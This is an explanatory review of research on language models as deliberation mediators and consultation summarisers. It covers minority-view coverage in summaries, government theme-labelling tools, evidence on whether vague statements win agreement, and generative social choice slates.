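The winning statements were not very specific, since a score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction but no details. But the election doesn't seem to be the cause, because the winners were slightly more actionable than the statements from one plain prompt, which involved no voting. Asking for specifics made a much larger difference.

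Low and colleagues included the most disagreeable statement as an alternative to statements that aim for the middle. It represented users badly and was no more actionable than most of the others, so moving away from the middle did not make statements more specific.

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being actionable, because a statement that names a deadline or a responsible body takes a position that some people will reject. The strength of this trade-off varies by judge, and only GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statements much less representative than the election winners.

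People played a much smaller part in this study than in the Habermas Machine experiments. The agents did the ranking and other models did the judging, so the results don't show what human participants would endorse. The agents' opinions were also rather uniform. Opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.75 when agents wrote from what they remembered about their users, and 0.65 when they had interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Some of the vagueness in the winning statements may therefore come from the opinions themselves.

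## Whose views are lost when a model summarises hundreds of opinions?

The Habermas Machine drafts statements for groups of about five people, but public consultations can be far larger. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs around 600 consultations a year and that some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually need a summary of the responses, which, unlike a group statement, nobody has to endorse. A summary can report that most people want one thing and a few want another, so including a minority's view takes up space but doesn't lose anyone's approval. The selection rules that might favour vague statements therefore don't apply. But minority views can still go missing, because a model that condenses hundreds of opinions into a page has to leave out most of the detail.

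### Early summaries on Polis

In 2018, about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve their town on Polis, an online platform where people write short comments and vote on one another's. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, later asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise the discussion. At first, they gave it the comments in batches and merged the results. The merged summary reported "general agreement" about traffic and "more mixed" views on schools, but left out what residents wanted.

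A newer version of Claude could read the whole conversation at once, and its summary was much more specific. According to the summary, one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue, while the other favoured harsher sentences for drug users. The prompt had also changed, so the longer input may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Small and colleagues also asked Claude for statements that everyone might support. It wrote lines such as "Our differences make us stronger together", which the researchers thought sounded typical of consensus statements in real Polis conversations.

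They warned that automated summaries might not reflect the full range of views. As a safeguard, they suggested that a model could score how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor could see which comments the summary had missed.

### A benchmark of 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) applies a similar comment-by-comment test on a large scale. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions. Five have two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five language models then summarised samples of these opinions, producing 750 summaries.

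Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- **Representativeness:** how well it reflects the rater's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it provides.
- **Neutrality:** whether it presents a balanced view of the issue.
- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

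Each rater also compared the summary with a second one. The models had not read the raters' opinions, so the ratings measure how well a summary represents someone else from the same population, which isn't quite the same as how well it represents the people whose opinions it summarises.

### Why the researchers trained their own judge

The researchers wanted to compare 18 models, each summarising 10 to 300 opinions at a time, and to score every summary against every opinion it was based on. That takes nearly 700,000 judgments, far more than people could supply.

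General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for human raters. Given the same instructions, the models produced ratings that did not correlate above 0.4 with people's on any quality. Examples helped only in some cases. After seeing five, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.42 for representativeness but only 0.12 for informativeness.

The researchers therefore trained DeliberationJudge, a small model that outputs scores instead of text. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary on each of the four qualities. It resembles the reward model of Bakker and colleagues, which predicts whether a person would approve of a summary, but it also predicts how well the summary covers that person's opinion. Its overall correlation with human ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model in the same test.

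A correlation of 0.48 is still moderate. Some of the remaining error may come from the human ratings, since each came from only one person. A more serious limitation is that the judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working. The organisers of a new consultation could not rely on the judge without first collecting human ratings on their own topic.

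### Small differences between models

DeliberationJudge's scores run from 0 to 1, but they are easy to misread. The researchers converted a rating of *r* out of 5 into

(*r* + 1) / 8,

which left room at both ends of the scale for the comparisons between summaries. A rating of 1 therefore becomes 0.25, a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, and one rating point is worth 0.125.

GPT-5 mini had the highest average score across the four qualities, at 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, had the lowest, at 0.550. Those scores correspond to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5. The order of the models is uncertain, especially for representativeness. The researchers could compare the judge's ranking with a human one for only five models, and the rank correlation for representativeness was 0.60, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

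Average scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets of opinions, but scores may also have levelled off because the first 100 people had already made most of the common arguments. A summary of 300 opinions would then need to include little more than a summary of 100.

The level average doesn't show whether rare views survive. Suppose that, as the number of opinions grows, a summary covers a tenth of them less well, and the scores for that tenth fall by 0.08. The overall average falls by only 0.008, which would be hard to notice on a graph. To find out whether particular people lose out, researchers have to score how well the summary covers those people's views separately.

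### Two kinds of minority

The researchers did this with 1,000 new opinions on the tariff question and 1,000 on the AI question. They defined minorities in two ways.

The self-declared minority were people who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Many of them wrote nothing unusual. One, like many other participants, was unsure whether tariffs would have a positive or negative effect and wanted more data.

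The detected minority were people whose opinions had unusual embeddings. The researchers first grouped the opinions on tariffs by stance and those on AI by topic. Within each group, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion with how crowded it is around that opinion's 20 nearest neighbours. On tariffs, they took the most isolated tenth of each stance group, which gave them 108 people. One detected participant thought that tariffs were good for public discussion because they restarted conversations about race. Another, who answered the question about AI, used AI to help ferment kombucha.

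The two minorities barely overlap. On both questions, less than 10% of the people in at least one group were in both. The reported intersection rate on tariffs was 1.8%. If this is a share of all 1,000 participants, 18 people were in both groups, and about 110 had declared themselves a minority. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance, so whether people felt their views were unusual was a very weak predictor of whether they wrote something unusual.

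Summaries represented both minorities less well than everyone else:

| Group compared with the rest | Question | Gap in representativeness | Approximate gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Self-declared minority | AI | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Detected minority | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Detected minority | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Detected minority | All ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
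| Random group | All ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The random groups were the same size as the detected minorities, so the gap isn't just a result of comparing a small group with a large one. But the judge could still be biased. DeliberationJudge learned mostly from ordinary opinions, so it might give low scores to unusual or hesitant ones even when a summary covers them. The true gap could also be larger than the table shows, because a model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to understate the differences between people. Asking the self-declared minority to rate the summaries directly would be a better test.

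Neither definition identifies the people on the smaller side of a question, because people can be wrong about what the majority thinks, and the detection method looked for unusual opinions within each side. These results therefore can't be compared directly with those of the Habermas Machine, whose first statements weighted the smaller side in proportion to its size.

### How much the gaps matter

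The largest gap, 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, is equivalent to about 0.64 points on the raters' five-point scale. A 4 for representativeness on that scale means that only minor nuances are missing, and a 3 means that the main idea is there but with gaps. So the typical loss for the self-declared minority on tariffs was at most about two-thirds of the difference between a 4 and a 3. The largest gap is also slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

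The average could also hide a few severe losses. A gap of 0.64 points might mean that most minority opinions lost a little detail, or that about one in six went from fully represented to completely ignored. The other gaps in the table are at most half that size, and some may not matter. A summary of 1,000 opinions about AI can reasonably omit the comment about kombucha. Omitting the argument about tariffs and race is harder to justify, because a policymaker may not have thought of it.

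The prompt probably contributed to the gaps. Models were asked for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages for any statistics, but not for minority views. The results therefore show what models do by default, and one extra instruction might change them. Using a more capable model did not close the gap for detected minorities, which across the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the smallest to GPT-5. The newest models tested are from the GPT-5 generation, which is now well out of date, and there seems to be no published rerun with later ones.

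It is also unclear whether people would do better, because the researchers had no human-written summaries for comparison. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) offers a rare comparison with human writing. Its researchers had model agents play Swiss lawmakers and sorted each party's agents into clusters by viewpoint. Model-written statements of at most 200 tokens (word fragments) generally covered more of these clusters than the party's own press release did. But a press release is a weak baseline because it is meant to present a united front, and the views came from simulated lawmakers.

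More of people's views may be lost when models write on their behalf than when models summarise what people wrote. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments people submitted. About 60% of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Fewer than 1% of the models' claims drew on personal experience.

### A detailed summary can still leave people out

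More precise wording does not make a summary cover more views. It can make it cover fewer, because when the length is fixed, detail about one view takes space from others. For example, "About 70% of participants expect tariffs to raise the price of imported cars" is specific but leaves out the views of the other 30%.

The researchers measured the minority gap only for representativeness. A low score could mean that a summary omitted a person's opinion or that it described the opinion too loosely for the person to recognise it. The results are therefore evidence that the summaries covered minority opinions poorly, but they can't show whether the cause was omission or vagueness.

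### What governments have checked

Several public bodies already use language models to read consultation responses. The UK government's tool, Consult, proposes a list of themes for each question instead of writing a prose summary. Officials edit the list, and a language model then labels each response with the themes it mentions. Officials can see how often each theme occurs and read the responses labelled with it.

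Makinson and colleagues evaluated Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers checked the labels for each response and corrected them where necessary. The evaluators measured agreement with the F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and Consult assigns only A and B, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses.

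Consult was much worse at detecting views that were not on its list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". Consult had apparently given that label to some people whose reasons didn't fit its list. Reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative responses and sometimes by mistake, so not every use marked a missing theme. They later said that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's first, longer list, so these themes seem to have been lost when the tool shortened it.

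The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, ran a larger evaluation on a consultation about disability benefits (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In the main phase, the average F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers in an earlier phase. Consult could score higher without being any better than a person, because the reviewers all started from its labels. Two people who separately edit the same text will usually differ more from each other than from the original. Reviewers in the main phase left 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would leave the same response unchanged only about 53% of the time.

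The evaluators also checked whether the final list of themes was complete. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, and the rate was almost identical for people with and without a disability. That is reassuring about common themes and about disabled people as a group, but about 3,200 responses still made a point missing from the list. When the evaluators tested whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes, they excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, the ones a minority is most likely to raise. They tested for bias only by disability status.

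The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a stricter test of a similar tool. For 11 questions, researchers drew up themes without seeing the tool's output, and the tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. About half of the tool's themes matched none of the researchers' themes. Some of these may have been errors, and others may have been real themes that the researchers missed or thought unimportant.

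The tool also looks for "golden insights", rare themes that could matter for policy. In live use, 90% of the golden insights on the officials' final lists came from the tool. But the officials started from the tool's suggestions and read only a random sample of responses, so they were unlikely to notice rare views that it had missed. If five people out of 10,000 make a point, an official who reads 200 responses has only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

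Conventional analysis has the same weakness, because analysts usually develop their themes from a sample. The department recommends reading 100 to 200 responses to do this, whereas the tool processes all of them. Analysts' themes can also be less specific than the tool's. Some of the department's past analyses used labels as broad as "Benefits (general)", where the tool listed particular benefits.

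The Department for Transport found no consistent demographic bias in how the tool labelled responses to three questions. It did not test whether the tool was less likely to create themes from some groups' responses. Its sample also had too few people over 70 or without qualifications to analyse either group.

All three evaluations are about themes and labels. Officials still write the report that ministers read, and none of the evaluations covers which views reach that report.

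Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's incubator Jigsaw, automates more of the writing. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, it identifies topics, sorts people's statements into them, and summarises both the statements and the votes on them. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes how Sensemaker was used in a later consultation in Bowling Green, the town whose comments Claude had summarised for Small and colleagues. There seems to be no published evaluation of how accurate Sensemaker is or whose comments its summaries leave out.

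## Does vaguer wording win wider agreement?

The case against approval-seeking mediators depends on the assumption that people accept vague statements more readily than specific ones. In theory, adding a commitment to a statement can lose or gain support, so only evidence about real readers can show whether the assumption holds. Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, because election candidates also decide how much to commit to. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues tested the assumption on statements from real deliberations.

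### Why ambiguity might pay

According to Tiemann's *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (2025), the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that parties try to be as ambiguous as possible to appeal to more voters. Politicians already believed something similar. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), Shepsle quotes a party boss who advised during Warren Harding's 1920 presidential campaign, "Keep Warren at home," because on tour somebody would ask Harding questions and he would try to answer them.

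Shepsle turned the idea into a mathematical model. A precise candidate is a point on a line of policies, and an ambiguous candidate is a lottery over several points, with odds that the voters know. Suppose the line runs from 0 (no rise in the minimum wage) to 10 (a very large one), and a voter is at 5. One candidate promises 7. The other is vague and would deliver either 5 or 9, with equal probability. The voter's choice depends on how quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance:

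| Dissatisfaction grows with | Precise candidate | Vague candidate (average) |
|---|---|---|
| the square of the distance | **4** | 8 |
| the distance | 2 | 2 |
| the square root of the distance | 1.4 | **1** |

If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, 9 is much worse than 7, so the voter chooses the precise candidate. If it grows with the square root, 9 is not much worse than 7, so the voter accepts the risk of 9 for a chance at 5. A voter at 7 would always choose the precise candidate, because the lottery can only move policy away from what that voter wants.

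*Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multiparty Competition* explains that, in this model, a vague challenger can beat an opponent at the median only if a majority of voters like taking risks on positions near the median.

A simpler explanation is that people read their own hopes into vague words. The café owner who takes "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" as a defence of present wages doesn't realise that the statement could mean anything else, so she isn't gambling. Voters might also value a vague candidate's flexibility, or dislike the candidate for being evasive.

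Negotiators who agree on a broad goal have a further reason to use loose wording, because they can sign the text now and argue later about how it applies to particular cases. Dong and colleagues illustrate the trouble this can cause with Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty. The question left real doubt about what a "Yes" would have mandated, and "Yes" lost by about a percentage point. Canada later passed a law under which the House of Commons judges whether such a question is clear enough. A single referendum can't show whether a clearer question would have won more or fewer votes.

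### Experiments with vague candidates

Real campaigns are poor evidence because candidates choose when to be vague, and presumably do it when it loses them the fewest votes. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, avoided this problem by assigning positions to fictional candidates at random. In August 2007 they asked 1,001 American adults how much the government should spend on services such as health and education, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Each person chose between a precise candidate, whose position was one point on the scale, and a vague one, whose position covered three. For example, a vague candidate might want to increase services without saying by how much. Half the participants saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw candidates identified only by letters.

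A candidate's position mattered far more than how precisely it was stated. Without party labels, support for the vague candidate was 4% when the precise candidate was much closer to the voter's own view and 94% when the vague candidate was much closer.

To isolate the effect of vagueness, Tomz and Van Houweling later repeated some of the choices, replacing the vague candidate with a precise one at the middle of the vague candidate's range. Without party labels, vagueness attracted voters in 39 of the 482 comparisons and repelled them in 35, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 4). With party labels, the net gain was 2.1 points (0 to 4).

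Much of the gain with party labels came from trust. Participants guessed that vague candidates from their own party were 0.32 scale points closer to them than the middle of the candidate's range. They placed vague candidates from the other party 0.11 points further away than the middle, which was not a significant difference. Vagueness gained candidates a net 5.3 percentage points among their own party's supporters and neither gained nor lost support among the other party's. These figures come from small samples of 114 and 136 comparisons, respectively. A group statement has no party label, so it may not benefit from this optimism unless participants already trust whoever wrote it.

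The averages cover choices that produced opposite results. Suppose a voter wants spending to stay the same and must choose between a medium cut and an increase of unstated size. In ties like this, where the voter was midway between unlabelled candidates, 64% chose the vague one. When the choice was between, for example, a medium increase and an increase of unstated size, only 32% did. An AI mediator choosing between "raise the minimum wage to $15" and "raise the minimum wage" faces the second kind of choice, where people preferred precision by about two to one. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that showing such similar positions together may have made vagueness look like a fault.

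Attitudes to risk affected choices roughly as Shepsle's model predicts. People who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose an unlabelled vague candidate. People who were extremely sure of their own view were also about 9 points less likely, although that estimate was less certain. If this carries over to deliberation, vague statements should lose some appeal as participants become surer of what they want.

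The experiment tested only moderate vagueness, on a single issue. Even the vague candidates ruled out four of the seven positions on the scale, whereas "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" doesn't clearly rule out any position on the minimum wage. Tiemann repeated the experiment in another country and got a similar result. A marked range of positions neither attracted nor repelled voters. But when voters read a text that left them unsure where a party might stand, they tended to turn away from the party. His texts imitated media coverage and may have made the party look bad in other ways, but participants in a deliberation also read a text with no marked range of possible meanings.

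Studies of real parties and politicians give mixed results. *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multiparty Competition* cites election research suggesting that ambiguity can win votes. Tiemann describes an experiment by Nasr with 22,000 people in fourteen European countries, in which the effect depended on the type of unclear message and the context. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas examined Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 US presidential election. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren.

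### Ambiguity and bridging on Polis

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to increase agreement, but their results went against this hypothesis. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which warned that selecting statements by agreement might favour bland ones.

They analysed four conversations on the discussion platform Polis. One, held in Taiwan in 2015, was about regulating Uber. The other three, on consumption, housing and energy, took place in 2022, when Austria's citizens' assembly on climate asked the public for ideas. Polis groups participants who vote alike, and it found two main groups in each conversation.

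A statement bridges the two groups if both of them support it. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the groups' rates of agreement with a statement, its bridging score is

min(*p*_A, *p*_B),

the lower of the two. Each rate is (agree votes + 1) / (agree votes + disagree votes + 2), which ignores people who passed. The added numbers prevent extreme scores when there are few votes, so a single vote in favour gives a rate of 2/3 instead of 100%.

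Here is an invented example with two proposals for ride-hailing:

| Proposal | Group A: agree, disagree | Group B: agree, disagree | Share of all votes in favour | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License every driver | 89, 9 | 29, 19 | **81%** | min(0.90, 0.60) = 0.60 |
| Insure every passenger | 69, 29 | 33, 15 | 70% | min(0.70, 0.68) = **0.68** |

Licensing wins on total votes because group A is larger and strongly supports it. Insurance has the higher bridging score because its less supportive group supports it more than licensing's less supportive group supports licensing. If vague wording helped unite opponents, vaguer statements should have higher bridging scores.

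The researchers measured ambiguity with the simulated version of DELTA, in which language models judge what a statement supports or rules out. They first removed comments that proposed nothing, such as "I have used Uber to hail a ride". For the main comparison, they also kept only statements that at least 20% of each group had responded to. This left 63 statements about Uber, 126 about consumption, 91 about housing and 133 about energy.

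Ambiguity had no significant linear correlation with bridging in any of the four conversations. The researchers then calculated rank correlations with other participation thresholds, from no minimum up to 90%. In the Uber and consumption conversations, these stayed between −0.30 and 0.16, and their confidence intervals always included zero. The housing conversation had one significant positive correlation, at a high threshold, which is no more than chance would produce across about 120 tests. In the energy conversation, vaguer statements had somewhat less support across the divide. The correlation there was negative at every threshold, and significantly so between 10% and 40%, where it ranged from −0.14 to −0.30.

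Dong and colleagues suggest that a vague proposal may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice. That would explain the energy result, but the other three conversations show no clear link between vagueness and agreement.

Noise in the measurements could have hidden a modest benefit. In the check on campus speech policies, simulated DELTA scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ones. If the simulation was equally noisy here, and its errors had nothing to do with bridging, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only about

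0.4 × 0.48 ≈ 0.19.

With 63 statements, the confidence interval around a correlation near zero extends about 0.25 in each direction, so the Uber data could easily miss an effect of that size. The larger Austrian sets were barely large enough to detect it. The simulated raters also read GPT-5's English translations of the Chinese and German statements, which may have added noise.

The comparison is also between different proposals by different people. Someone who writes "The energy companies are robbing us and must be stopped" is being both vague and divisive, while a careful participant may write a precise compromise. If people who write vaguely also tend to propose divisive things, vagueness would look unpopular even if it had no effect of its own. Length could also distort the comparison, since longer statements can be both clearer and more persuasive. Dong and colleagues didn't adjust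 for it. A better test would randomly assign participants to see a vague or a precise version of the same proposal.

### Milder support and little change in opposition

The second analysis used statements that a mediator wrote. Dong and colleagues took the winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly on eight questions, including the minimum wage and asylum policy. They left out a ninth question, about whether the internet had been good for humanity, because it isn't about what anyone should do. They kept only the 203 discussions that began with at least one person on each side, which gave them 1,706 agreement ratings on a seven-point scale. Since DELTA scores are comparable only within a question, they ranked each statement against others on the same question.

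As ambiguity increased, the share of people who strongly agreed fell significantly. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral together rose by about the same amount, and the share who disagreed changed only modestly.

This matters for systems that count endorsements without regard to their strength. Suppose ten people rate a specific statement and a vaguer one, and the only difference is that two people drop from "strongly agree" (7) to "slightly agree" (5):

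| Statement | Number of 7s | 6s | 5s | 4s | 2s | Mean | Scores of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **5.3** | 7 |
| Vaguer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 7 |

The two statements tie on a head count and on the lowest score. The specific statement has the higher mean, and it also wins a pairwise vote because the two people who changed their ratings prefer it and nobody prefers the vaguer one. If one of those two had dropped to neutral instead, the specific statement would also win the head count, by 7 to 6.

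On this evidence, counting endorsements wouldn't reward vagueness, contrary to critics' fears, but it could miss much of the harm vagueness does. If a model tends to write vague drafts for other reasons, counting endorsements will do little to correct it, but a rule that accounts for strength of support or order of preference might. The Habermas Machine's elections use rankings, so they can reflect a loss of enthusiasm.

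Specific wording may look more popular in this analysis than it is, for two reasons. First, the analysis included only statements that had won their group's vote. A specific draft that annoyed several people would probably have lost, so the specific statements that remain may be unusually popular. Second, the groups differed. Five people who already agree on most of the details give the machine more definite material to work with, and they are also more likely to agree strongly with the result. In that case, their existing agreement would be producing the specific wording, and the wording itself might have little effect on how strongly they agree with the statement.

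### Specific demands across a conflict

The peacebuilder study by Konya and colleagues tests a narrower claim, that specific statements can't win support on opposing sides. About 120 people took part in its joint phase, in three groups: Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Israeli Jews. The researchers scored each statement by the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed with it in the least supportive group. This is the bridging score extended to three groups, without the adjustment for small numbers of votes.

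Participants also ranked the five demands to world leaders and, separately, five messages to people living in the region. A first place was worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on. The ranking score is the average of these points within each group, then across the three groups, so that each group had equal influence.

| Statement, slightly shortened | Lowest agreement in any group | Ranking score |
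|---|---|---|
| **Demands to world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| International fund to prepare for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |
| Civil society's inclusion in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |
| **Messages to residents** | | |
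| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The demands to world leaders show no sign that vaguer wording won more agreement. The call to recognise trauma is probably the vaguest, and it had the lowest agreement, though only by a few points. If the three groups were about equal in size, each person accounted for about 2.5 points, so these differences mean little.

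The rankings separate the demands much more clearly than the agreement rates do. The ceasefire and hostage demand scored 0.88, which requires about three-quarters of people, averaged across the groups, to have ranked it first. The call to recognise trauma scored only 0.27, although its lowest agreement rate was just two points below that of the ceasefire and hostage demand. An organiser who looked only at approval would have missed this difference in priority. But the gap depends partly on the counting method. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, put the trauma demand second.

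The messages to residents give some support to the critics. Almost everyone could condemn violence, while the more pointed demand to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement in the study. But even in the least supportive group, 84% agreed with that demand, which is still high, and the two messages had similar ranking scores.

These results show that fairly specific demands can win support from every side, at least among people who have chosen to work for peace. They don't show how often this happens. An algorithm had picked out the ideas with broad support before the final vote, and Konya and colleagues deliberately published only some of the results, so readers can't compare the successful statements with the ones that failed. The study also had no control group.

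An earlier stage of the project shows how more precise wording can resolve an objection. Before the joint phase, each group separately discussed which actions by the other side would make dialogue impossible. One of the Israeli Jewish group's "red lines" was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers and stakeholders reviewed it, some objected strongly that the rule might stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. The reviewers resolved this by defining "justification" more narrowly as claiming that the attack was morally right, so that a neutral account of its causes was acceptable.

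## Can several statements represent a group better than one?

The peacebuilders could narrow their definition of "justification" because both sides accepted the narrower one. On some questions, no wording is acceptable to both sides, so a single statement has to be vague, have only weak support or leave some people out. A slate is a small set of statements that may contradict one another, so no statement in it has to please everybody. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), the Habermas Machine is meant to write statements that people with different views might jointly endorse, while "generative social choice" is meant to produce a set that represents the participants proportionally.

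*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. Social choice theory studies rules for turning individual preferences into group decisions, and usually starts from a fixed list of options. Here, a language model writes the options and predicts how each participant would rate them, and an algorithm uses the predictions to assemble the slate. Separating the model from the algorithm let Fish and colleagues prove what the algorithm achieves when the model makes no mistakes, and then test how many mistakes the model makes.

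### One round at a time

Suppose 100 people have described their views and the slate will have five statements, each representing 20 people. In each round, the algorithm looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is highest. If that rating is 6, at least 20 people rate the statement 6 or more, and lower ratings don't affect the choice. The algorithm adds the winning statement to the slate and assigns it to the 20 people who like it most. The next round considers only the other 80, and so on until everybody has a statement.

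A larger version of the earlier wage group has 60 cleaners, 20 teachers and 20 café owners. Statements A (fair pay for everyone), B ($15 over three years with tax relief) and C ($30 immediately) are the same as before. Statement D is to leave the minimum wage alone and cut taxes for small firms.

| | Cleaners | Teachers | Café owners | 20th-highest rating, round 1 | 20th-highest rating, round 5 |
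|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| **B** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | **5** |
| **C** | 7 | 2 | 1 | **7** | 2 |
| **D** | 1 | 4 | 7 | **7** | 4 |

In the first round, C and D tie at 7, and the platitude comes last. Over the first four rounds, C wins three and D wins one, in an order that depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Only the teachers remain for the fifth round. They like A and B equally, so either could win it.

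The last round is the most likely to produce a vague statement. With only 20 people left, the 20th-highest rating is also the lowest, so the algorithm applies the egalitarian rule, under which A did well in the small group. The people who remain may also have little in common, except that none of the earlier statements suited them best.

### Balanced justified representation

The algorithm is designed to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Let *uᵢ*(*a*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *a*, and let *w*(*i*) be the statement on the slate that represents person *i*. A slate of *k* statements for *n* people meets the condition if there is a way to assign *n*/*k* people to each statement (rounding where necessary) such that no group of *n*/*k* or more people can find a statement *a* and a rating level *t* with

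*uᵢ*(*a*) ≥ *t* and *uᵢ*(*w*(*i*)) < *t* for everyone in the group.

With 100 people and five statements, this means no 20 people all rate the same alternative statement at or above a given level while each rates their own assigned statement below it.

A slate of five rewordings of A fails. Everyone rates their assigned statement 5, but the cleaners all rate C at 7, so any 20 of them have a valid complaint at level 6. So do the café owners, who all rate D at 7. A slate of three Cs, one D and one A passes, because only the teachers rate their assigned statement below 7, and they rate nothing in the table above 5.

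An older condition, plain justified representation, would not have caught the problem. Fish and colleagues used it in an early version of their work, where each person either approved of a statement or didn't. Under this condition, a group can complain only if its members approve of nothing on the slate, so no group can complain if the slate includes one platitude that everybody approves of. Balanced justified representation is stricter because it uses degrees of approval and limits how many people each statement can represent.

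The limit also stops a slate from misrepresenting how common each view is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel to *Generative Social Choice* with the same main title, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side leaves nobody out, but it suggests that the group is evenly split.

The condition uses a shared level *t* because, for some groups, no slate can meet the stricter requirement that no 20 people all prefer the same alternative to their assigned statements. The weaker condition can always be met, and the proof is short. Suppose 20 people had a valid complaint about a slate from the algorithm, with alternative *a* and level *t*. In the round when the algorithm first set one of them aside, all 20 were still present, so *a* was available with a 20th-highest rating of at least *t*. The algorithm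 therefore chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, and assigned it to 20 people who all rated it *t* or higher. At least one of them was among the complainers, which contradicts the complaint because a valid one requires all the complainers to rate their assigned statements below *t*.

The condition rejects a vague statement only when enough people prefer the same specific alternative, so it doesn't directly penalise vague wording. If everybody rated A at 7, five copies of A would pass. A would also pass if people wanted specific things but disagreed about which. Suppose that instead of agreeing on $30, the cleaners split into four groups of 15 who each want a different figure and rate everything else at 5 or less. None of these groups would be large enough to complain.

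### Getting a model to predict and write

The proof assumes perfect predictions and a model that always finds the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with a survey in which 100 Americans answered open questions about abortion and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, predicted each person's fifth rating from their answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. It did about as well when the ratings were from different people on the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from learning which statements were popular.

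Writing the statements was harder. In an earlier version that used GPT-4, the model's statements for large numbers of people "tended to be milquetoast", probably because it wrote them to satisfy everyone. The model was also bad at finding 20 people who might agree, but good at writing for such a group once it was given one. The researchers therefore used separate methods to group like-minded people, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the candidate with the best predicted ratings.

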